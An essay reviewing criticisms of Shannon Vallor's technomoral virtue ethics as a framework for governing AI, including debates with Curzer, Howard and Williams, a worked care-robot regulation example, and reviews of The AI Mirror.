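# Criticisms of Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtue ethics as a framework for governing AI

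## What does Vallor propose, and how is it meant to guide AI?

Technomoral virtue ethics is a theory of how people can live well with new technology, including artificial intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor set it out in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argues that better machines will not secure a good future unless the people who build and use them also become better. She names twelve character traits that people will need, which she calls technomoral virtues, and draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to explain how people could acquire them. The book discusses AI alongside social media, surveillance, robots and biomedical enhancement. Vallor later wrote a book specifically about AI, *The AI Mirror* (2024).

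### Virtue ethics and its rivals

Most ethical theories belong to one of three families. Deontologists start from duties and rules. Wendell Wallach, who interviewed Vallor for the Carnegie Council in 2022, put the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in this family. Consequentialists start from results and hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill measured that good in happiness. Virtue ethicists start from the person who acts and ask what makes a good character and how people develop one.

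Suppose an engineer discovers, a week before launch, that a hiring program marks down applicants over fifty. A deontologist looks for the relevant duty, perhaps a duty to treat applicants fairly even if that delays the launch. A consequentialist compares the harm to those applicants with the harm of launching late. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest and fair person would do in the engineer's place, and also what sort of engineer someone becomes by ignoring such problems. All three may well tell the engineer to speak up. Their advice differs when no rule quite applies and nobody can predict the results, which are the cases that interest Vallor.

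Good traits are not enough without practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case that no rule settles. In *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, an introduction to virtue ethics for designers of computer interfaces, Gorichanaz (2022) gives the example of a person who tries to be courageous but cannot read the situation, and so is merely foolhardy.

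No one is born with the virtues. People acquire them by repetition, much as they acquire a skill. Virtue ethicists therefore tend to reject the excuse "that's not who I am" from someone caught in a pattern of harmful behaviour. As Vallor told the Carnegie Council, what people do repeatedly is who they are. She came to the subject after seeing smartphones and Facebook change how her students talked to one another. If habits form character, then technology that changes habits also changes character, and she found almost nothing about this in the rule-based and utilitarian literature of the time.

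### From an unforeseeable future to the need for character

Vallor's argument starts from the claim that people are increasingly unable to foresee how new technologies will change society. She calls this "acute technosocial opacity" in the book's introduction, *Envisioning the good life In the 21st century and beyond* (2016). Confucius and Aristotle could assume that their students' children would face much the same moral situations as they had. Nobody can assume that now, and Vallor thinks this weakens both modern rivals to virtue ethics.

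Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a person tests a principle by asking whether she could will that everyone in her position act on it. This works well enough for lying, since she cannot will a world in which everyone lies whenever it would spare them trouble. The test is much less useful for judging a world in which surveillance systems record everything people do. Vallor argues that a person can't will or reject that world without knowing who would control the recordings, who could see them and what they would do with them. Gorichanaz gives the more familiar example of asking in 2005 whether it would be good for everyone to be on Facebook.

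Utilitarians, the consequentialists who aim at the greatest happiness, need to know how likely a technology's possible effects are, and Vallor thinks nobody can tell them. Those effects depend on what many people and organisations do at once, and on how the technology combines with others. Geoengineering, for example, might avert a catastrophe or cause one. Mill thought people could make these calculations because they had inherited centuries of experience of what makes people happy, but Vallor doubts how much of that experience still applies.

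This argument is convincing about whole ways of life but much less so about ordinary wrongdoing. Vallor herself calls it unethical that carmakers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests, and she does so without forecasting anything. Many questions about AI are similar. For example, a developer can know that faking a safety evaluation is wrong without predicting the distant future. Opacity shows only that rules and forecasts sometimes fail to provide guidance, most often when the technology is new.

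At that point somebody has to use judgment, which takes more than cleverness. In the Carnegie Council interview, Vallor imagined a vicious person who is very good at deciding under uncertainty and analysing trade-offs, but whose decisions all turn out to be self-serving or harmful to others. Judging well therefore also requires noticing what matters and caring about it. Both depend on character, which people form by practice.

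Vallor acknowledges that even a wise person cannot see the future. She says no ethical framework can remove this uncertainty, and she offers hers as a strategy for coping with it, "not an ethical solution". She compares the technomoral virtues to a blind man's cane, which does not let him see the road but does let him feel the next step and adjust. This comparison is probably the best way to understand the advantage she sees in character. A person of good judgment can notice that conditions have changed and respond, whereas a rule stays the same until someone with judgment revises it.

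The argument's final step concerns scale. Technologies made in one country now affect people everywhere, so steering them takes collective decisions across cultures, and no existing ethical theory commands assent across all of them. Vallor does not expect one to. She told the Carnegie Council that no single framework could be meaningful to all humans in all places and times. What she thinks people can share is a set of practices for improving their own character, which she finds beneath very different ideas of the good life. Damien Williams's review, *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), picks out the four commitments that she attributes to virtue traditions generally:

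- some idea of the highest human good;
- a view of the virtues as states of character that people cultivate;
- a practical path for cultivating them;
- a conception of what human beings are generally like.

Each tradition gives these headings different content. Vallor's plan needs only enough people to take part for global practice to shift, not universal agreement.

Vallor acknowledges a circularity in her proposal, which she calls a "bootstrapping problem". People need some wisdom to see that they ought to invest in wisdom, and their existing vices and biases get in the way. Her solution is to alternate between improving people and improving technology. Schools and communities use traditional methods of moral education to make people want better technology. Designers then build technology that supports better habits, and people with better habits go on to build and choose still better technology.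 The process has to start with education, and she wants societies to commit serious money and effort to it very soon.

### The seven practices and the twelve virtues

Moral self-cultivation is the deliberate practice by which people form their own character over time. Vallor finds seven elements of it in her three traditions:

1. **Moral habituation:** doing right, or nearly right, things again and again until they come more easily and even give pleasure.
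2. **Relational understanding:** knowing one's roles and relationships, and what one owes to others as a parent, colleague or citizen.
3. **Reflective self-examination:** checking one's conduct regularly against the person one hopes to be.
4. **Intentional self-direction of moral development:** taking charge of one's own improvement because one sincerely wants it.
5. **Perceptual attention to moral salience:** noticing which facts of a situation matter morally.
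6. **Prudential judgment:** choosing well among the available means to a good end.
7. **Appropriate extension of moral concern:** caring about the right beings to the right degree, strangers included.

Gorichanaz stresses that Vallor regards the practices as lasting parts of virtue itself, so nobody completes them as one completes a course. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* adds that people have to carry them out together. An AI team that reviews its mistakes every month, and asks each time whom it had failed to think about, would be exercising several of the practices at once.

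The virtues that Vallor hopes people will develop in this way are familiar ones. She describes them as existing moral capacities in a new alignment, and her list is open to additions. Her own headings give the gist of each:

| Virtue | Vallor's gloss |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respecting truth |
| Self-control | Becoming the author of one's desires |
| Humility | Knowing what one does not know |
| Justice | Upholding rightness |
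| Courage | Intelligent fear and hope |
| Empathy | Compassionate concern for others |
| Care | Loving service to others |
| Civility | Making common cause |
| Flexibility | Skilful adaptation to change |
| Perspective | Holding on to the moral whole |
| Magnanimity | Moral leadership and nobility of spirit |
| Technomoral wisdom | Unifying the other virtues |

Four of these virtues bear most directly on governing AI. One is courage, which Vallor defined in a May 2016 talk as "intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of emerging technologies, as Raicu reported in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*. Because this definition requires both fear and hope, a regulator who only dreads AI falls short of the virtue, as does an investor who has no fear of it.

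Civility is the most openly political trait on Vallor's list. She defines it as "a sincere disposition to live well with one's fellow citizens" in a globally networked society, a meaning that has little to do with manners. It includes deliberating with other citizens about policy, defending one's own idea of the good life while listening to theirs, and working with them towards goods that everyone expects to share.

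Magnanimity is an old word for greatness of soul. Raicu describes Vallor's modern version as "moral ambition and leadership" in technology policy, research, design and use. An example might be a laboratory head who argues for a safeguard before any rival has adopted it. In 2016 Vallor thought the world had far too few such leaders.

Technomoral wisdom differs in kind from the other eleven virtues. Vallor treats it as the general condition of someone who has cultivated the others and can use them together to live well with technology. For instance, honesty and care can conflict when a company decides how much to tell frightened users about a flaw, and it takes wisdom to act with both. Vallor thinks communities need this wisdom as much as individuals do.

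### What "governing" means here

In most writing on AI policy, governing AI means making and enforcing rules. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) therefore connects the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles with deontology. The paper gives virtue ethics the role of shaping the character and practices of the developers, researchers and organisations whose choices determine what an AI system is like. Its suggestions include multidisciplinary ethics boards and continuing education for engineers.

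Vallor's framework is about governing in this broader sense. It concerns the designers who decide what to build, the users who form habits around it, the regulators who write and apply the rules, and the citizens who argue over what the rules should be. It contains no licensing scheme, audit procedure or list of banned uses, but Vallor does not offer virtue as a replacement for them. In Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, she treats regulation and corporate responsibility as equally critical, and in 2016 she had already written that the virtues would need the support of local and global institutions.

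Writers on governance still use the framework in roughly this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that virtue ethics and care ethics supply "what compliance cannot see", and takes from Vallor the question of whether an institution has the character to look after data well. Its example is the external advisory council on AI that Google set up in 2019, which lasted a week. An auditor with a checklist could have recorded that Google had an ethics council, but judging whether the company was sincere about it requires assessing its character.

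Vallor is concerned only with human character. A separate line of research aims to give virtues to machines. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, sets out an agenda for training artificial agents to have stable ethical dispositions. AI companies have taken up similar language. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the constitution that Anthropic issued for its model Claude in January 2026, which sets out the character the company wants the model to have, including honesty, care and open-mindedness. Gorichanaz corrects researchers who had wondered how to quantify a "courageous algorithm", explaining that virtue ethicists want to help people practise courage. Even if a chatbot were perfectly honest, Vallor would still want to know whether the people who sell it and rely on it are honest.

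### The critics

The main exchange over the book began in March 2017, when Emily McRae, Howard Curzer and Don Howard commented on it at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Kansas City. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published their papers in 2018, including Curzer's *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech*. Vallor replied to each of them in *Technology and the virtues* (2018), which shares its main title with the book.

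Critics make three objections in these papers, the reviews of the book and later work on AI ethics. They say the framework gives designers and policymakers too little guidance about what to do, relies on character where institutions and power matter more, and joins Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions that do not fit together.

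## Does the framework tell designers and policymakers what to do?

Suppose a regulator must decide whether nursing homes may use a new care robot. The robot lifts residents out of bed, reminds them to take their medicine and chats with them in the evening. Many residents have dementia, and the homes are short of staff. The regulator can refuse the robot or approve it, with or without conditions, and she has to publish her reasons.

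Critics who doubt that Vallor's twelve virtues would help her much can put their case in three steps:

1. Governing AI means making decisions about particular systems, such as this robot.
2. A list of virtues does not settle those decisions.
3. So the framework cannot govern AI by itself.

Vallor could accept this conclusion, since she never proposed to do without laws and institutions. The important question is how much the virtues help the regulator reach a decision, and whether the regulator could have reached it without them. Philosophers use the term "action guidance" for the help an ethical theory gives someone deciding what to do in a particular case. Even Vallor's admirers don't expect much action guidance from her. Graeff (2024), in *Technology and the Virtues book review*, calls hers the best book on technology ethics but warns that it "won't tell you what to do given a specific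 dilemma".

### An old objection to virtue ethics

Decades before Vallor's book, Louden (1984) argued in *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics* that virtue ethics in general, as a theory about good people, offers little help to someone choosing how to act. The advice to "do what a virtuous person would do" is also hard to follow, because it is hard to tell who is virtuous. Some acts damage a community so badly that its members need a list of forbidden acts, whatever the character of the person who commits them. Louden concluded that ethics needs both virtues and rules, and that neither can replace the other.

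The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse answered that virtue ethics already has rules. Each virtue yields an instruction ("do what is honest") and each vice a prohibition ("do not do what is dishonest"). These rules can guide the regulator. If the manufacturer left several falls out of its trial report, she needs no further theory to know that this was dishonest and that she should not rely on the report.

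Rules such as "do what is honest" and "do what is caring" are much less useful when they conflict. Suppose a resident asks the robot every evening when her husband is coming home, and he died ten years ago. The truth will make her grieve all over again, but the comforting answer is a lie. The regulator has to decide what the manufacturer may program the robot to answer, and the two rules seem to require different things. Vallor would leave the matter to technomoral wisdom, but advice to be wise does little to help a regulator who is unsure what to do.

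Hursthouse responds that no moral theory should be expected to work like a manual that any clever teenager could apply, because moral decisions are hard and take experience. This is a good defense of virtue ethics as a guide to one's own life, but a weaker defense of it as a way of governing, because a regulator has to give instructions to thousands of people she has never met, some of them unwise, and has to treat manufacturers consistently.

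### An abstract list

The philosopher Benjamin Huff raised a version of the objection against Vallor's own framework. His 2017 review was largely favourable, but he found the framework highly abstract and her list of virtues looser than traditional lists. Honesty and courage each concern a particular kind of good or danger, while flexibility and perspective are more general, and Huff suggests that an Aristotelian might see them as features of any virtue. His more serious complaint is that Vallor provides an outline but leaves most of its content undetermined. He points out that she herself admits people have never been less certain what honesty looks like as a virtue.

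This admission makes it harder to defend Vallor with Hursthouse's rules. The rule "Do what is honest" helps only people who know what honesty requires, and people often don't know what it requires of care robots. If a robot tells a resident "I missed you," its manufacturer may say that this fools nobody, any more than a talking doll does, while the resident's daughter may think it fools her mother every night. Both can claim to respect the truth, which is how Vallor describes honesty.

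Huff also sees an advantage in the looseness, because it lets other people extend the list. He would add discretion, the disposition to share or withhold information as the audience and context require. A regulator with this virtue in mind would ask who can watch the recordings from the robot's camera. The framework works well as a source of questions that a busy official might forget to ask, though the official still has to find the answers. Vallor's own chapters on particular technologies often work the same way. As Gorichanaz notes, she asks how social media could cultivate a shared respect for truth, and she draws attention to emotional aspects of care that the designers of care robots may overlook.

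### Need, care and changing habits

Howard Curzer also criticises Vallor by name. He first doubts that technology makes her virtues any more necessary than before. Vallor replies that a virtue can be "particularly essential" today if it stands out among the traits people now need, even if it also stood out in Aristotle's time. She argues that some virtues, including empathy and perspective, do have to reach further than they used to, because people can now wreck the planet for future generations and research done in one country can affect the supply of clean water or vaccines in another.

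Vallor is convincing about those two. For the rest of the list, her reply answers Curzer but makes the framework somewhat less useful as a guide to action. If people need honesty today for the same reasons as ever, calling it a technomoral virtue teaches the regulator nothing about robots. An account of how honesty has to change would help the regulator. Vallor and Curzer agree that technology demands new versions of the old virtues, and Curzer lists eight ways in which they must be transformed. Vallor gives the example of staying informed, which a good citizen could once do by turning on the nightly news but which now requires different habits. She has not done the same for honesty in a robot's conversation.

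Curzer and Vallor disagree most sharply about care. Curzer argues that people will need the virtue of care less as machines take over the work of caring. Vallor flatly rejects this, regarding care as a basic moral skill without which nobody can flourish with others. She hopes automation will let people care better and more readily. She also notes a tension in Curzer's position, since he says elsewhere that care robots will probably enhance human caring. She agrees that they might, but thinks other outcomes are just as plausible and that the virtues of designers, users and regulators will determine which one occurs.

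A robot that does the lifting might free a nurse to sit and talk with a resident, or it might allow the home to employ fewer nurses. Someone who thought of care only as a set of tasks could miss the difference, because the lifting gets done either way. Vallor's account gives the regulator a reason to find out how much time staff spend with residents before and after the robots arrive, but it gives no standard for how much time is enough. Being told that the outcome depends on how virtuous she is does not help her decide what to do.

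Curzer's last challenge is that if technology keeps changing the situations people face, they may never repeat anything often enough to form the stable habits that virtues depend on. Vallor calls this "a legitimate concern". She first suggests that people cultivate habits of improvising and experimenting well. Her model is the Confucian treatment of ritual, in which an aesthetic element keeps ritual responsive rather than rote. But she accepts that a habit may stop being a habit if it becomes too fluid. In that case, she says, there may also be a limit to how fast and how often new technologies ought to disrupt people's social lives and institutions. She argues that no law of nature or economics requires constant disruption, and that "the pressure must be put on the mechanisms of innovation" to leave room for people to develop.

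This is probably the closest Vallor comes in her reply to a policy, and it shows that a theory of character can have consequences for institutions. Suppose the robot's software changes every month. Nurses who have just learned when to trust it and when to step in would have to learn again. The regulator could reasonably require the manufacturer to save up major changes and release them once a year, and Vallor's argument would give the regulator a reason for this that doesn't depend on accident rates. But Vallor doesn't set a limit or say who should enforce one, so the regulator would have to choose the interval herself.

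### Can a strategy be enough?

Vallor generally answers demands for more guidance by saying that she offers a strategy for coping with uncertainty, not a solution. Nobody knows, for example, what ten years of robot care will do to nursing homes. A critic can't fairly fault her for lacking a procedure that nobody else has either.

But a strategy can still be judged by what it recommends. In the case of the care robot, humility and flexibility suggest that the regulator should approve it in a few homes, visit them often, listen to the residents and keep the power to withdraw her approval. This is sensible, but a consequentialist who knew how little anyone could predict would recommend the same trial, to collect better evidence. The virtues may make the regulator more likely to run the trial honestly and pay attention to what the residents tell her, which is a real benefit, but they would be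 helping her follow the advice well without changing it.

Whether people with better characters make better decisions about technology is an empirical question. Vallor's reply succeeds against critics who want a complete answer in advance, but it doesn't show that her strategy works, or that it works better than a set of principles.

### What a principle or a law would settle

Principlism is an approach to applied ethics based on a short list of general principles. It came into AI ethics largely from medicine. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a paper on testing language models on clinical ethics, lists the four medical principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, acting in the patient's best interest, and justice in distributing care. Autonomy includes the right to refuse treatment. If the regulator extends this right to robots, she can decide one part of her case. A resident who understands the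 choice may refuse the robot, and the home then has to find a person to lift her. A caring regulator might well reach the same conclusion without the principle, but the principle gives the resident something to cite when she complains.

Other parts of the case need something more exact than a principle:

| Decision | What the virtues add | What they leave open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
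| May the robot lift residents? | Attention to fear and dignity as well as injury | How many accidents are too many | A maximum accident rate |
| May its camera record? | Concern for people who can't object | Who may watch, and for how long the home keeps the recordings | A rule on access and deletion |
| May homes with robots employ fewer nurses? | A reason to value human company | How much company is enough | A minimum staffing level |
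| May a resident refuse the robot? | Patience with her reasons | Whether her refusal is final | The principle of autonomy, if she is able to decide |

Someone has to choose the numbers in those rules, and they can't be derived from a principle, so the virtues matter again here. A regulator who has never noticed how lonely the residents are will set the staffing level badly. Once she has set it, though, an inspector doesn't need wisdom to check whether it is being met.

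Principles also have some of the same problems as virtues. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, reports that engineers know the usual principles but find them hard to apply, and that it can be unclear which principle should take precedence when two conflict. If a resident refuses a lift that would prevent bedsores, respect for autonomy conflicts with concern for her interests, much as honesty conflicted with care in the case of the dead husband. Critics of Vallor can't fairly object that virtues conflict if the principles they rely on also conflict. Their better argument is that people can write down principles and laws, publish them and check whether anyone has broken them.

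Ratti argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) that many critics of AI ethics judge one kind of work by the goals of another. Principlists ask whether a system's tasks and purposes endanger values that society already holds. Working out how to build a system that respects those values takes different skills, so it is a mistake to fault the principles for lacking technical detail. Vallor could similarly reply that a theory of character isn't meant to supply a licensing test. This defence is limited, because she also says that regulators' virtues will help to determine how care robots turn out, so regulators may fairly ask what her theory offers them.

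### Attempts to put virtue to work

Several researchers have tried to make virtue ethics more specific. Hagendorff (2020) offers one of the most detailed proposals in *AI virtues*. He cites Vallor as a source and directs his criticism at AI ethics codes. He argues that companies face little or no penalty for breaking these codes, and cites research that found ethical principles had no significant influence on software developers' decisions.

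Hagendorff began with surveys of published AI guidelines and grouped the recurring principles. For each group, he asked which trait would make a person likely to satisfy those principles without supervision. He arrived at four basic virtues. Justice corresponds to fairness and non-discrimination, honesty to transparency, responsibility to accountability, and care to safety and privacy. He added two more to help people act on the first four. Prudence helps them recognise their own biases, and fortitude helps them resist pressure, for example by insisting on a pilot study when managers want a risky product on the market quickly.

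This list is easier to use than Vallor's, but its specific guidance comes from the principles. An engineer learns from a fairness guideline that the care robot should work equally well for residents of every size and accent, and the virtue of justice motivates her to test whether it does. Hagendorff therefore addresses how to get people to act on what they know, but adds little to the guidelines on what they should do. In 2020 he wanted AI ethics to focus less on principles and more on virtues. By 2022 he was presenting virtues as a complement to principles, and he conceded that virtue ethics is perhaps less apt to inspire laws.

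His evidence also doesn't fully support his proposal. If codes of ethics fail to change decisions, companies have reason to try something else, but it doesn't follow that training in virtue will do better. He recommends measures such as discussion groups, managers who set a good example, and less stress and time pressure. He cites business ethics studies in which an organisation's ethical climate did affect conduct. But those studies cover workplaces in general, and none tested his six virtues on people who build AI.

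Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (2025), applied Hagendorff's virtues at a bank in the Netherlands. Seven employees, including four data scientists, spent about two and a half hours with a trained facilitator discussing how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime. They considered the experience of a colleague who had taken a call from a customer with an Arabic surname. The bank had frozen the customer's account after donations to an Islamic foundation, and procedure required the colleague to pass the call to the anti-terrorism department. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

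Participants imagined themselves taking that call and said what they would have felt, thought and done. Wilders and colleagues then condensed the participants' views into short maxims, some of which contradicted each other. According to one, empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, but according to another, people should minimise empathy and make room for it only when the machine is uncertain. The group agreed on a duty to protect human dignity, and the researchers conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and fortitude. Their evidence is the minutes of a single session, and they did not measure whether anyone at the bank later made a different decision. A manager looking for a policy on frozen accounts would have had to choose between the maxims.

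Researchers who apply virtue ethics sometimes turn back to rules when they need a verdict. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) uses the codes of conduct of two professional bodies for computing and engineering to apply virtue ethics to interface designs that manipulate users, partly because people may not agree on what the virtues are. A 2025 survey of research on aligning AI with human values, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, lists the "lack of specific guidance on ethical behaviour" among the weaknesses that researchers find in virtue ethics, and flexibility across contexts among its strengths. Both papers discuss virtue ethics in general, not Vallor's version.

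Gorichanaz stays closer to Vallor, matching each of her seven practices of moral self-cultivation to existing research on interface design. Designers already study how people form habits, for instance, but seldom ask whether the habits are good ones. He suggests that changes such as Instagram's experiment with hiding the number of likes and Twitter's prompts to read an article before sharing it might support better conduct. Similarly, a designer of care robots could have the robot suggest that a nurse visit a resident who has had no company all day.

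Gorichanaz leaves the question of how working designers would respond to the framework to future research. He also suggests measuring people's virtues with psychological tests before and after they use a system. For the care robot, such a study could record how patiently nurses treat residents before the robots arrive and a year later.

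## Can good character govern a technology shaped by companies and states?

A study of the nurses' patience could find no change at all in a year when the owner of the nursing home halved their number. The nurses did not make that decision, and they could not have reversed it by being more virtuous. Cases like this lie behind the complaint that Vallor's framework is too individualistic. Her critics make three separate claims under that heading:

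- Don Howard, a commentator at the 2017 session, argued that individual virtue is not enough and that communities need virtues of their own.
- Damien Williams argued in 2018 that Vallor leaves out the people who profit from the present state of affairs and will defend it.
- G. J. van Bussel argued in 2025, in a review of *The AI Mirror*, that reforms like hers put moral burdens on individuals while powerful institutions stay as they are.

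Vallor can meet Howard's point by adding to her theory. Answering Williams requires an account of how anyone would overcome the opposition. Van Bussel's charge is the most serious because, if it is right, companies could use Vallor's ideas to avoid reform.

### Virtues for communities

A civic virtue is a trait that makes a community and its members good at deciding and acting together. Howard wanted Vallor to work out which civic virtues the people who make, sell, use and regulate technology would need. His main example was "Socratism", a community's habit of asking what it is trying to achieve and whether its practices still serve that aim and the wider society. A care-robot company with this habit might ask every few months whether it is still trying to help residents or has begun trying to prolong conversations because longer ones impress buyers. One engineer can ask this, but she is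 unlikely to change the product unless her colleagues consider the question normal and her managers feel obliged to answer it.

In her 2018 reply, Vallor agreed with Howard and said she had already begun to sketch a book on the subject. She wrote that people who cultivate themselves only as wise users and consumers will not be able to preserve the systems of finance, transport, defence and food production that now span continents. She also suggested further civic virtues, including mediation, or skill at bridging conflicts between other people, and loyalty, which she thought needed rethinking because people now have duties to future generations they will never meet.

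Vallor's framework covers more than private life. She counts at least eight of her twelve virtues, including civility, as having strong civic importance. But she admitted that she had sketched the framework's collective side only in "the barest of outlines".

Howard's proposal also led Vallor to ask whether an organisation can have a character at all, which she could not answer. She imagined a company or government agency that consistently shows moral courage. That courage might be just the combined effect of brave employees and executives, or it might belong to the organisation itself. The second possibility is difficult because most virtue traditions require the right beliefs, feelings and motives as well as reliable conduct, and a company may not be able to feel anything. Vallor was also unsure whether an organisation could carry out her seven practices of self-cultivation.

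The 2026 work on data governance that borrows from Vallor assumes that institutions can have a character, though that question is unsettled. A regulator can manage with a weaker assumption. If a robot company lets any engineer halt a release, forbids managers to punish her for it, and has kept to this under three chief executives, the regulator can rely on the company without deciding whether it feels courage. The regulator is relying on a procedure and a record of people following it. The procedure also reduces the courage engineers need, since they can't lose their jobs for speaking up. Virtue ethicists can welcome such procedures, but the procedures reduce the role of character in governance.

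### People with reasons to resist

Procedures like this one cost money, and the owners may not want them. In *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations*, Williams praises Vallor's book as a "fantastic schematic" but objects that she seems to expect people to change the world by cultivating themselves and their societies. Some people will resist because a more thoughtful approach to technology would "undercut how they make their money".

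Williams reconstructs how Vallor's book might bring about change. Ethicists would read it and take up the philosophy of technology, then persuade policymakers and entrepreneurs to treat the public differently. Persuasion is the weak point, because the philosophers have only arguments and the entrepreneurs have large incentives to ignore them. Williams concludes that the philosophers would need far more power and influence, including authority to oversee companies, and that society would need political mechanisms for changing what it values.

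Competition is a harder problem than Vallor's bootstrapping problem, which education might ease. An executive who knowingly sells a harmful product because it is profitable doesn't need to be taught about the harm. Vallor could rightly call him greedy, but if he reforms, a competitor may take his customers and go on selling the same product.

By 2022 Vallor was making a similar point, telling the Carnegie Council that most ethical theories, Confucian as well as Western, have treated ethics as a matter of individual character and individual decisions. She said that this "doesn't cut it" when the problems affect the entire planet. She described an ethics of collective decision-making as something "that we don't have and that we desperately need". This was a considerable concession, because in 2018 she had treated civic virtue as the next stage of her own project.

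She also explained why good intentions so often fail in Silicon Valley. In her account, many people there see clearly what a sustainable future requires, but those who want to build for the next century struggle to find investors. Economic, political and media incentives all discourage this kind of work. She mentioned stories of people in the industry buying refuges in New Zealand because they expect disaster, and asked why they stay on the course that frightens them. She concluded that the broken incentives need a political solution.

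These remarks show that Vallor has noticed the resistance Williams describes, but they also pose a problem for her theory. If people who understand the danger and fear for their own children carry on regardless, more understanding will not stop them. A virtue ethicist might reply that they lack courage, and some of them surely do. But a founder who has the courage to insist on a slower, safer product will have no company to run if nobody invests in it.

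### Ethics or power?

In the same interview, Wallach asked whether ethics was too weak to change the industry's direction, or had even become a way for corporations to look good. Vallor responded by discussing a view she attributed to Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and political effects. On that view, people need to talk about power, not ethics.

Vallor refuses to choose between ethics and the critique of power. She argues that critics who give up on ethics surrender the word to people who have "cynically stripped it" of its use against unjust power, and lose any way of telling legitimate power from illegitimate power. She points to Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus argues against Socrates that the good is just whatever the rulers say it is, a view that someone with no ethics has to accept.

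Her argument works against anyone who really wants to do without ethics, since complaining that AI companies have too much power already assumes a view about how much they ought to have. It gives less support to virtue ethics in particular, because a theory of rights, or a principle that power needs the consent of the people under it, would also distinguish legitimate from illegitimate power, and could set more exact limits on what companies may do. Vallor granted that the kinds of ethics now in use lack the right concepts for dealing with power, and that corporate interests have largely captured the mechanisms for legitimising it.

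Vallor made a better case for virtue ethics near the end of the interview. Aristotle, she said, understood the good life as living well with others in a community, and worked backward from that shared goal to the traits people would need. Her example of a failure to pursue this goal was Twitter, where people debated politics at all hours but the design gave them little help in listening to one another and deliberating. A regulator concerned only with false or illegal posts might never think to ask for a better design. Vallor's theory gives the regulator a reason to ask, and in this case the company, not its users, would have to make the change.

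### What *The AI Mirror* adds

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor compares AI systems trained on data about people to mirrors, because they reflect what some people have already said and done. She fears that societies relying on them will repeat old injustices and lose confidence in human judgment. In *The AI Mirror book review*, Graeff (2025) stresses the political side of this fear, that citizens who leave hard moral choices to machines weaken their capacity for self-government. Graeff also welcomes her call for engineers to refuse some applications of AI and connects it with his own view that engineers have civic responsibilities.

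The 2024 book is more direct than the 2016 one about who benefits. Vallor describes technology leaders as a self-appointed "natural elite" (quoted in van Bussel, 2025, *AI as a Mirror*). According to *Review of The AI Mirror* (Story, 2024), she also argues that when longtermists, who give great ethical weight to the far future, urge donors to move large sums into AI research, they only consolidate power and worsen inequality. Williams's objection therefore fits the 2016 book much better than the 2024 one.

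Vallor says that *The AI Mirror* is not about how to govern or regulate AI. According to a review in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, she still calls on society to "change the economic incentives of the current AI ecosystem", which she thinks reward only short-term profit. She argues that people already know how to govern dangerous technologies but "gave up the political will to do it", largely because they came to believe that regulation stifles innovation. In response, she points to the history of cars and aircraft, where driver licensing, traffic laws and safety engineering did not stop carmakers from innovating.

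The history of cars gives good support to regulation but only mixed support to a defender of virtue. Traffic laws apply to all drivers, whatever their character, and a reckless driver who fears losing her licence may slow down without becoming more prudent. Vallor could fairly answer that voters and officials had to care about road deaths before anyone passed those laws. If so, character matters most before a law exists, and afterwards wherever the law leaves room for judgment.

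Van Bussel summarises the book's closing proposals as moral education for technologists, the cultivation of technomoral virtues, and AI governance reforms that emphasise transparency and accountability. Other reviewers wanted more detail about the reforms. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in their review *The AI Mirror*, expect some readers to ask what practical wisdom means when Vallor offers "little guidance in the area of AI governance", though they warn against asking too much of one book. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, finds that her recommendations sometimes lack concrete prescriptions for institutions. Lee thinks the book's real answer is education, through institutions that train citizens to imagine and choose their own futures.

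On Lee's reading, institutions matter mainly because they help people develop good character. But the new incentives Vallor demands also require institutions that do a different job, such as regulators that can fine companies. Vallor has worked on the subject. Her University of Edinburgh staff profile, *Shannon Vallor*, lists research grants on responsibility and on governance and regulation within a British programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, which ended in 2024. It also lists a programme she led from 2022 to 2025 to connect academic, industry, policy and regulatory work on responsible AI. Her book, however, leaves readers to work out who should change the incentives, and how.

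### Powerless engineers and shifted burdens

Van Bussel calls Vallor's emphasis on ethics training laudable but thinks Vallor overestimates how much power individuals have inside a corporation. Even engineers who care about ethics work under pressure to put shareholder value first. Training makes an engineer more likely to object to a product but gives her no more say over it. If she learns that her company's care robot records residents in the bathroom, she can object, resign or go to the press, but the company can replace her and sell the robot anyway.

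Vallor could reply by drawing on a point she made to Nonprofit Quarterly (2024), that people can build up virtues only if they have "the opportunity to make decisions" about how they treat one another. Her example was an email program that drafts replies, so that the sender never stops to ask whether the answer is honest or kind. By the same reasoning, an engineer who only carries out instructions gets no practice in judgment, so anyone who wants virtuous engineers has a reason to give them real authority. Van Bussel recommends worker ownership as a check on corporate power, and Vallor's point about practice is a second argument for something like it.

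People who work for governments can be just as constrained. In the same interview, Vallor described governments that had asked for AI models to detect benefits fraud. Developers trained these models on past decisions biased against single parents, disabled people and immigrants, and a failure of this kind brought down the Dutch government in 2021. A fair-minded caseworker who sees only a fraud score and cannot question it can do little to help a family it wrongly flags.

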